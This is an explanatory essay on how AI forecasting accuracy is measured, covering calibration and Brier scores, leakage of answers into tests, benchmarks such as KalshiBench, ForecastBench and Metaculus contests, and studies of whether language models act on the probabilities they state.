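| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0 points |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 20 points |

Her 20% forecasts match what happened, but her 80% forecasts were too confident. The calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of forecasts, so hers is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Real forecasts rarely fall on a few round numbers, so researchers sort them into bands, such as 70 to 80%, and calculate

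calibration error = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |*f*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|.

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of forecasts in band *i*, *N* is the total, *p*ᵢ is the band's average stated probability, and *f*ᵢ is the share of its events that happened.

A small sample can make a good forecaster look bad. If ten events each have an 80% chance, six or fewer will happen about 12% of the time. The formula also uses only the size of each gap, not its direction, so chance gaps in different bands add up instead of cancelling out.

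Eight of the 20 events happened, a base rate of 40%. Someone who forecast 40% every time, without reading the questions, would get a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The forecaster in the table scores 0.22. Separating the likelier events from the less likely ones lowers her score by 0.04, but her 80% forecasts were too high, which raises it by 0.02.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

These scores mean little if the model's training data included the results. A model trained on text from 2025 may give 97% to the winner of a 2024 election because that text reported who won. Telling the model to ignore the results does not help much. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to answer as if they did not know the results.

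Answers can leak through web search as well. Search engines sometimes give an article the wrong date, so a model restricted to pages from before an event may still read about it. Several early claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from tests that used past questions and had this weakness. In one, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system led only after the researchers rescaled its probabilities, which they did not do for the crowd's, and an informal repeat on other questions did not reproduce the lead.

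*AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on a system that searches the web and combines several forecasts, was more careful. On two past rounds of questions, the system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111. Its developers found leaks in only 1.65% of the search results, but their test on live questions covered just 64 markets, too few to show whether the system or the market price was more accurate. The safest test uses events that happen after the model's training data ends and, if the model can search the web, after it makes its forecast.

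### KalshiBench and the plain models of 2025

Kalshi is a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts on real events. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know*, used it to build KalshiBench, a set of questions with known outcomes. Nel gave five leading models 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among them. The models saw only each question and its description.

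Calibration errors ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. About 40% of the events happened, so always answering 40% would have given a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Claude did slightly better, at 0.227. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that extra reasoning made calibration worse.

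The prompt's wording casts doubt on the second conclusion. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". A model that answered "no" and was 90% confident in that answer should therefore have written 10, but could easily have written 90. The last two columns of this table should roughly match if a model used the scale as intended.

| Model | Calibration error | Times it answered "no" | Times it gave "yes" less than 50% |
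|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |

Only Claude's probabilities come close to how often the events happened. GPT-5.2 almost certainly gave its confidence in its own yes-or-no answer instead of the probability of the event. When it wrote 90 or more, the event happened only 34% of the time, but its answer was right about 72% of the time. The other three models seem to have made the same mistake on some questions. Claude was the only model to beat the base rate, and it also seems to be the only one that understood the scale.

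Even after allowing for this, the models were somewhat overconfident. If 10% for "yes" counts as 90% for "no", their average confidence in their own answers was 74 to 82%, while 64 to 69% of the answers were right. The gap was about 5 percentage points for Claude, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen. In a later tournament, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eight models forecast the same questions at a standard and a higher level of reasoning. All eight scored better at the higher level, which also contradicts the idea that reasoning hurts.

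Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future*, ran a larger test with a simpler prompt. They gave six models the text of questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and asked only for a probability. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. The larger of two older Qwen models did about as well as the base rate, and the smaller did worse. Newer or more expensive versions of Claude were no more accurate than the others.

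According to the study, the training data of three of the Claude models ran past June 2025, so it may have included some of the answers. But leakage cannot explain the main result, because Opus 4.1 scored best and its data ended in March 2025. The models also had no access to the news, and a person who had read no news for months would probably not do much better than the base rate either.

### ForecastBench

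The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. ForecastBench regularly issues new sets of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that training data therefore cannot contain the answers.

Each round has 500 questions, half of them "dataset" questions and half "market" questions. A program writes the dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and some are about one-off events that no dataset covers.

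Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the squared error of the forecast. If the market price is 0.6 and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.16. A forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, so its adjusted score is −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. ForecastBench then converts the average score to a Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for answering 50% to everything.

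In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test assumes that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, then calculates the probability, *p*, that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For Cassi's system *p* was 0.41, and for the others it was 0.14 to 0.16. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. But a value of 0.14 does not establish equality, and some of these systems may well be a little worse.

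Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute judged the results more consistent with AI and superforecasters being about equal than with AI being ahead. It announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results from that round had appeared by early December.

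### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a more direct contest, FutureEval, in which people and automated forecasters ("bots") answer the same new questions. Metaculus picks ten professionals for their record on its site and gives them three days to discuss and answer each question. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus selects the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then combines each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

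On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and *h* is the probability the humans gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
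| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (*p* = 0.935) |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the humans did, such as 0.57 instead of 0.70. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%, and in summer it was about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. The small improvement between spring and summer could also easily be due to chance.

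The best people may still be better than the best single bot. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals outscored all 274 bots, compared with nine who beat all the bots in spring. With so many bots, a few should rank high through luck alone, so it is more impressive that professionals took the top places. Combining bots narrows the gap, but only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

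AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, where they held five of the top ten places in August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete. He works with one of the companies whose system has placed near the top. Even so, he treats the Cup as closer to an exhibition match than a strict comparison.

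### A human baseline from 2024

The sharpest criticism of ForecastBench comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result. Its *Not So Fast*, published a week after the July announcement, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly revised their forecasts, although discussion and revision are central to how they normally work. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that about eight people answered each question, whereas the company normally uses at least 16. The AI developers, meanwhile, have had two years to study the kinds of question that appear.

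The baseline is old, but the superforecasters were more accurate than the market on the 57 market questions from that exercise that have resolved, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100. The comparison also favours the humans in one respect, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out. It sets a single AI model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of its members.

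Metaculus's contests answer this objection better, because their professionals are current, work as a group and face the same questions as the bots. In July, Good Judgment cited those contests as evidence that humans led by a large margin. This was true of the results up to 2025, but the lead disappeared in the two contests of 2026. The contests do not establish how a full team of superforecasters would do, because Metaculus's professionals are a different group and most of its questions resolve within a few months.

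### Copying the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price with each market question, so a model could do well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well such copying would do. The table gives scores on market questions as of August 2026, with higher scores better.

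| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own plain models, no price shown | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| The price shown, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| The market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the plain models, which include many old ones, were barely better than a coin toss. They improved greatly with the price, but would have scored better if they had copied it exactly. The price in the prompt is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, so a system with web access could look up a newer one. Even copying the newer price would have scored only 72.3, so copying alone cannot explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasons.

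Other evidence on whether AI forecasts add information to market prices is mixed. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint from a small forecasting company, finds that leading models added almost nothing to the market price up to May 2026, and that superforecasters added far more. *AIA Forecaster*, a paper by the system's developers, reports a test on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the average of its forecast and the market price was more accurate than the price alone, which could happen only if some of its errors differed from the market's.

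Good Judgment also describes a test in which the *Financial Times* had an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market, but its written reasons show it relied heavily on market prices. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low nineties. They were right, but a single event is weak evidence, and a market price of 92% would have had a Brier score less than 0.01 worse than theirs.

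Copying matters less in FutureEval, where the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The score of 51.5 suggests that some models depend heavily on having a market price to start from, which is a problem for anyone who wants a forecast on a question that no market covers.

### Luck among hundreds of entries

With hundreds of AI entries and one group of humans, at least one AI system is likely to beat the humans by luck. Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price and found that 442 were significantly worse. Two were significantly better, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, but neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the entries that were not significantly worse.

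Dominus argues that those two results deserve separate attention because others had already singled out both forecasters. This argument is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored well, probably on many of the same questions. Early leads can also fade. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April, when more questions had resolved, only one did.

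Metaculus largely avoids this problem by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and comparing the team with the professionals on another. A bot that was merely lucky on the first set is no more likely than any other bot to be lucky on the second. The near-tie in FutureEval is therefore stronger evidence that the best AI systems have caught up than any single system's rank on ForecastBench.

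### Plain models and built systems

The systems at the top of these rankings use language models as components. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, discards old or irrelevant results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final number. Many developers also rescale the result to correct for past overconfidence, or cap it so that one misread article cannot produce a badly wrong forecast of 99%. Search matters most for questions about current events. *AIA Forecaster* reports that removing search in a live test made the Brier score 3.6 times as high.

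Metaculus enters plain models in the same tournaments to measure how much this extra machinery helps. In the fall of 2025, the five best systems that used it beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The scores of new plain models were rising by about 0.9 points a month, so the lead equaled roughly six to twelve months of progress. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts it at about nine months. Plain bots had done better in earlier contests. One came second of 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025, but the best plain bot in spring 2026 came 18th of 173.

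Estimates differ on how far plain models such as ChatGPT and Claude lag behind systems built for forecasting. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that several people in the field thought nine months was too low. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put the lag at about six months and expected plain models to match top humans by the end of the year. Metaculus projected in May, by extending a straight-line trend, that plain bots would pass its professional forecasters around June 2027. Six to twelve months is a reasonable range for the lag, but no contest has yet shown a plain model matching the best human forecasters.

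Even Metaculus's "plain" bots get more help than a typical chatbot user gives. They receive a summary of recent news and a prompt that asks for the usual course of events and for a scenario in each direction. They also answer every question five times, and the software combines the answers. Typing a question once into a chatbot with search turned off is much closer to the test by Li and colleagues, in which good models beat the base rate by only about 0.03.

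### One answer from a chatbot

When some systems built on language models are called "as good as superforecasters", the comparison is between averages. Over many questions, most of them short-term and precisely worded, these systems have about the same average error as a group of expert forecasters. Two forecasters with equal averages can still disagree about most individual events, so a superforecaster might give a different probability for a particular event. In FutureEval's spring contest, the average scores were almost equal, but the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while the bots won by larger margins when they did better.

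Accuracy also varies by subject, which the average doesn't show. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.129 on weather questions and 0.229 on geopolitics, although only 34 questions were about geopolitics. Many of the questions in these averages are also easy. About half of ForecastBench's market questions come with a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already consider the outcome nearly certain. Performance on such questions is weak evidence of how well a model would forecast a contested vote or a new product. These contests also haven't tested how well the systems answer "what if" questions.

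A user can borrow some methods from systems built for forecasting. She can state exactly what would count as a "yes" and by what date, have the model search for recent news, ask the same question in several new conversations, and take the median answer. If the answers range from 30% to 70%, no single answer deserves much trust, even if the model ranks high on a leaderboard.

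## Whether models act on the probabilities they state

An accurate probability is useful only if the model's decisions agree with it. If a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 5% but orders a test that makes sense only above 30%, its forecasts are a poor guide to its behavior. Researchers test this by asking for a probability in one conversation, offering bets or decisions in others, and comparing the answers. Tang and Kejriwal's belief conditioned accuracy, an early version of this test, scored a model's bets against its own valuations. In recent tests, the strongest models mostly act on their stated probabilities when they reason first. Without reasoning, some models state a good probability but make choices that don't reflect it.

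### Reading a probability off a series of choices

A researcher can find a model's revealed probability by offering it a contract at rising prices and noting the switching point, where it stops buying. The contract might, for example, pay 1 if it rains tomorrow. With nine prices from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's choices can form 512 patterns, and only ten of them are consistent with a single probability. A model that decided each purchase by coin toss would produce one of those ten about 2% of the time.

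Many ordinary decisions have the same structure. Suppose a false alarm costs 3 and a missed event costs 7. If the event has probability *p*, raising the alarm is better when 7*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above 3/(3 + 7) = 0.3. Deciding whether to buy ten rain contracts at 0.3 each is the same choice, because the buyer gains 7 if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't. Sun and colleagues worded their decisions in terms of these two costs, keeping the sum at 10 and varying the split to get nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

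A model's estimate of how often it would buy something may be wrong. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares a model's choices with its own estimates of how likely it was to make them, and the two produced markedly different demand curves. Asking for an estimate is quicker, but a researcher has to offer the model actual choices to find out how often it would buy.

### The Brier score as a sum of bets

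The Brier score of a stated probability is also the result of a long series of such choices. Take a judge who states *p* and buys the contract at every price *τ* up to *p*. Compare her with someone who knows the outcome in advance. If the event doesn't happen, the judge loses *τ* on each contract she bought. If it does happen, she misses a gain of 1 − *τ* at each price she refused. Call her loss at each price *ℓ*(*τ*), and let the outcome *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Then

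(*p* − *y*)² = 2 ∫₀¹ *ℓ*(*τ*) d*τ*.

The Brier score is twice the average loss over all possible prices. If the event happens, the losses occur at prices from *p* to 1 and add up to (1 − *p*)²/2. If it doesn't, they occur at prices from 0 to *p* and add up to *p*²/2. Doubling either total gives the Brier score.

Bets at nine prices, from 0.1 to 0.9, are enough to approximate the Brier score closely. Suppose each bet pays 1 if the event happens. A judge who states a probability of 0.75 refuses only the bets priced at 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, she misses gains of 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0.3. Each price represents a tenth of the range, so we multiply the total by 0.1 and double it, which gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06. The exact Brier score is 0.0625. If the event doesn't happen, she loses the prices she paid, 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.7 = 2.8, which gives 0.56 against an exact score of 0.5625.

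The Brier score gives equal weight to every decision threshold, but most users have only one. A doctor who orders a test whenever the probability of disease is above 0.1 would order it whether the forecast was 0.5 or 0.9, even though those forecasts have very different Brier scores. The score also doesn't measure how good a model's decisions are if the model doesn't act on the probabilities it states.

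### How often the two probabilities agree

Sun and colleagues tested this on problems for which they knew the correct probability. Each problem listed past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then described a new case. The correct probabilities ranged from 2% to 98%. The table shows how often a model's nine decisions about the new case had a single switching point.

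| Model and reasoning level | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85% | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 4, reasoning | 100% | 94% | 88% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71% | 59% | 45% | 45% |

When the choices had a single switching point, the stated and revealed probabilities were close for the top three rows and further apart for the others. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are because it excludes every case in which their choices contradicted each other. It excludes more than half of the cases for Qwen 3.6 with five features.

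A second analysis covers all the decisions and splits the expected loss into loss from the stated probability and loss from the choice. Suppose the correct probability is 0.35 and the price is 0.3, so that refusing the contract gives up an expected gain of 0.05. If a model states 0.2 and refuses, its choice follows from a wrong probability, so the whole 0.05 counts as loss from the stated probability. If it states 0.35 and still refuses, the 0.05 counts as loss from the choice. Loss from the choice can also be negative, as when a model states 0.2 but buys anyway, because that choice is better than the one its stated probability implied.

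The next table gives average losses with three features, as a percentage of the largest loss a single decision could cause. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model and reasoning level | Total | From the stated probability | From the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 2.9 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
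| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 4.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 14.9 | 1.7 | 13.1 |

Turning reasoning off hardly affected the stated probabilities, but it made the choices of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite much worse. GPT-5.5's poor choices came partly from calculation errors, since without reasoning it also made mistakes when the prompt supplied the probability. People who use a fast model without reasoning may therefore do better by asking it for a probability and comparing that with the threshold themselves.

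With five features, the stated probabilities became the main weakness of the strongest models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at high reasoning, lost 1.6% on its decisions but would have lost 2.6% if it had followed its stated probabilities. It seems to have reached better estimates when deciding than when stating a probability. Some of the loss comes from an ambiguity in the problems. The correct probability depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt didn't include this rule. A model could reasonably have looked only at past cases with exactly the same features, and by that standard the average total loss was 25% lower.

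Models can make better decisions when they state the probability first. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so when its own stated probability was already in the conversation, although the probability was no more accurate than before. Similarly, models that could see their earlier answers gave later answers that were consistent with them.

### The same decision in different words

A decision can be posed as a bet or in other ways, and the wording can affect what a model chooses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of survey experiments. They posed each decision in three ways. In the medical cases, a model might be told to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease, told that a missed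 case is nine times as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. For a model that maximizes its expected points, the threshold is 10% in all three versions.

Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, showed little of this effect and came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. Caution about bets could be ordinary risk aversion, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational. Either way, the probability revealed by a weaker model's decisions depends on the wording, and the model will look less confident when offered a bet than when given a rule about screening.

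Smolin and Wilder then tried to use a single hidden number to explain all of a model's answers about a case. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, it predicted answers they had held back. When two cases had different answers, the number ranked them correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models' stated probabilities alone provided more than 90% of that predictive power. Weak models' stated probabilities were much less predictive.

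A model's stated probability can differ from the one its choices reveal even if it always acts on its estimates, because it may reach a different estimate each time it reasons about a case. When two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning text. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reduces this problem by asking for each probability five times and averaging the answers. It then presents the same threshold in many forms. For example, a threshold of 25% can be a premium of 100 for insurance that pays 400, or a stake of 100 on a bet that returns 400.

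### Acting on a probability that is too high

A model that acts on its probabilities will still lose money if they are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts that paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing. Accepting a contract makes sense if the chance of success is above 50%. The researchers picked the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and offered nine contracts in a row, showing the model its earlier results.

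All the models remained overconfident, even after seeing their own failures. Their decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, though its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate.

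Barkan and colleagues interpret Claude's behaviour as risk aversion. Another possibility is that its choices reflected the failures more than its stated probabilities did. Either could explain why a model states 60% and refuses an even bet. Offering the same bet on a coin known to land heads 60% of the time would help distinguish the two explanations, because a risk-averse model would refuse that too. The researchers had also turned reasoning off, the condition in which Sun and colleagues found the largest gaps between stated probabilities and choices.

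### Testing without knowing the model's preferences

All these comparisons rely on the costs or payoffs in the prompt, but in real use a model may have preferences of its own, such as strongly preferring not to miss a disease. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces two tests that work whatever the model's preferences are.

The first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used to decide. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 20 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. In total, 30 of the 100 are ill, so the 30% is perfectly calibrated. But the patients it diagnosed were three times as likely to be ill as the others. A model that judged all 100 equally likely to be ill could not have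 told them apart, so this model's decisions must have used information that its stated probability left out.

The second test checks whether, as the stated probability of disease rises, the model shifts towards actions that are better if the disease is present. Both tests are necessary, because a model that picked its probabilities and its actions at random would pass the first.

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The first two used real patient data, and the other two used statistical models that a paediatric expert built. GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout each judged 200 cases per task, five times each. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

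All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but many of the failures were small. To measure their size, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the other models. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. Rounding could account for some of it, since a model that states 30% for both a 27% and a 33% risk loses information even if its stated probabilities are otherwise accurate. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six showed no clear violation, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

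A failure means that no agent that roughly pursues its own goals, whatever they are, could hold the stated probabilities and make those choices. Passing is weaker evidence because it shows only that some such agent could. A model that always stated half the probability it acted on would pass both tests, since giving more weight to avoiding a missed disease would explain the same choices. Setting fixed penalties in the prompt, as Sun and colleagues did, would expose that model, but it can't show whether a bad choice comes from a calculation error or from preferences that override the instructions.

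A model can also act on its stated probabilities without those probabilities being consistent with one another. Yamin and colleagues checked whether each model's probability for a patient equalled the weighted average of its probabilities after learning one more fact, as the rules of probability require. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

### Betting with play money

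In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) let models choose how much to bet, whereas the models in the studies above could only accept or refuse bets on terms the researchers set. Six models each answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether each answer would be right. The predictors only made predictions in the control condition, but in the betting condition they also started with 1,000,000 units of an imaginary currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, at even odds. Each predictor went through the questions three times per condition, so the three made 5,400 predictions in each condition.

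The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). The amounts bet were more informative.

| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

Only 2 of the 170 largest bets were wrong. Todasco concludes that stakes reveal a confidence that a plain yes or no hides.

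The result is less impressive than it looks, partly because the answering models differed widely in accuracy. Four of them got 90 to 97% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Always betting on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the predictors were in either condition. A predictor could learn this rule from the results it saw after each round of 25 questions, without judging any question individually. Still, about ten of the 170 large bets should have lost even if all of them had been on the strong models. The predictors therefore probably also took the questions into account when setting their stakes, although the repeated runs covered the same answers and are not independent evidence.

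Timing also matters because the table pools all four rounds. A predictor's total stakes in a round could not exceed its balance, so in the first round it could stake at most about 6,700 per prediction on average. By the fourth round, the average balance had grown to 4.3 million, enough for almost 29,000 per prediction. Predictors had more to stake once they already knew which models were weak, and accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds.

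Even without these problems, nobody could convert a stake into a probability. At even odds, a bet has a positive expected gain whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. To maximize its expected balance, a predictor should have staked the maximum on the predictions it was most confident in until its money ran out. The predictors spread their money far more widely. In one first round, Qwen staked one unit on every prediction. It was right 70% of the time, so staking 6,600 on each would have won it about 400,000.

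### Stakes as weights for several models

A payout rule can give the size of a stake an exact meaning. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed one for combining the forecasts of several models whose owners don't share their data or internal numbers. Each model reports a probability and a stake *w*. Once the outcome is known, it receives

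payout = *w* × (*S* − *B* − *cw*).

*S* is the model's own score under a proper scoring rule, such as a Brier score reversed so that higher is better. *B* is a benchmark that depends only on the other models' forecasts and stakes. The last term is a charge that grows with the stake, at a rate *c* that the operator sets.

A model can't influence *B*, so its expected payout is highest when it reports its actual degree of belief, whatever it stakes. If it expects to beat the benchmark by *A*, its expected payout is *wA* − *cw*², which is highest at a stake of *w* = *A*/(2*c*). With *A* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, the best stake is 0.1 and the expected payout is 0.005. Doubling the stake to 0.2 would reduce the expected payout to zero. A model that expects to do worse than the benchmark should stake nothing.

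An older rule, which has no such charge, multiplies the stake by the gap between the model's score and the stake-weighted average of all the scores. If a model has any expected advantage, a larger stake always increases its expected payout, so it should stake the maximum. Otherwise it should stake nothing, which means the stakes don't show whether an advantage is slight or large.

The operator averages the forecasts, weighting each by its stake. If one model stakes 0.3 on a forecast of 0.8 and another stakes 0.1 on a forecast of 0.4, the combined forecast is (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4)/0.4 = 0.7. The operator may have to pay out more than it takes in, but a higher *c* limits the possible deficit.

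Luo and colleagues tried this on small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered research questions, and for each question one randomly chosen copy saw the relevant abstract. A simple average of the four was right 72% of the time, and weighting each copy by its confidence raised this to 79%. Weighting by stakes gave 87%, about one percentage point below a central system with access to every copy's internal numbers.

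Another test shows why confidence is a poor substitute for a stake. The private evidence usually made the correct forecast less certain, so the informed copy seemed less confident than the others, and weighting by confidence always gave it the lowest weight. The combined forecast had a KL divergence of 0.61 from the correct one, compared with 0.26 for a simple average and 0.02 with stakes. Both the simple average and the stakes method did worse as more uninformed copies joined. With 12 copies, the divergence was 0.49 for the simple average and 0.13 with stakes.

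### What a stake means to a model with nothing to lose

Ramsey and de Finetti used bets because people care about money. Todasco's imaginary currency exists only in the prompt, so a model that loses it all is no worse off when the conversation ends than one that wins. Any effect the currency has on a model's answers must come from the text the model reads. Todasco suggests that a falling balance may draw more attention to mistakes than the word "wrong" does. The experiment can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the role, because the control prompt called the model a careful forecaster and the betting prompt called it an expert gambler who hoped to earn a lot.

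In the system that Luo and colleagues built, a small separate network takes the language model's internal numbers as input and sets the stake. After each payout, training adjusts this network but not the language model, so stakes that lose become smaller in similar situations. This works without any part of the system having to care about winning. The stake is a learned prediction of when the model will beat the others, which may differ from anything the model would state about itself. Training can also change the language model itself, using rewards that work as bets.

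When the stake is only text, the model may be imitating people. Its training data includes many descriptions of gamblers who bet heavily on sure things and lightly on doubtful ones. Weaker models' extra caution when a decision is a bet and Qwen's one-unit stakes both look more like human habits than calculations of expected gain. Imitated bets can still be informative, because a model can't convincingly play a shrewd gambler without some estimate of which bets are good, and its stakes will reflect that estimate.

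Changing the price of a bet is a better test of whether bets measure a degree of belief. A model that only copied a gambler's manner would not be expected to stop buying near the probability it had stated in a separate conversation. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning stopped close to that probability, with a single switching point in every case. Smolin and Wilder also found that, for the most capable models, answers about two kinds of decision predicted choices in a third kind that their method had not used. Both results suggest that these models' bets and stated probabilities come from much the same estimate. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the estimate is a belief.

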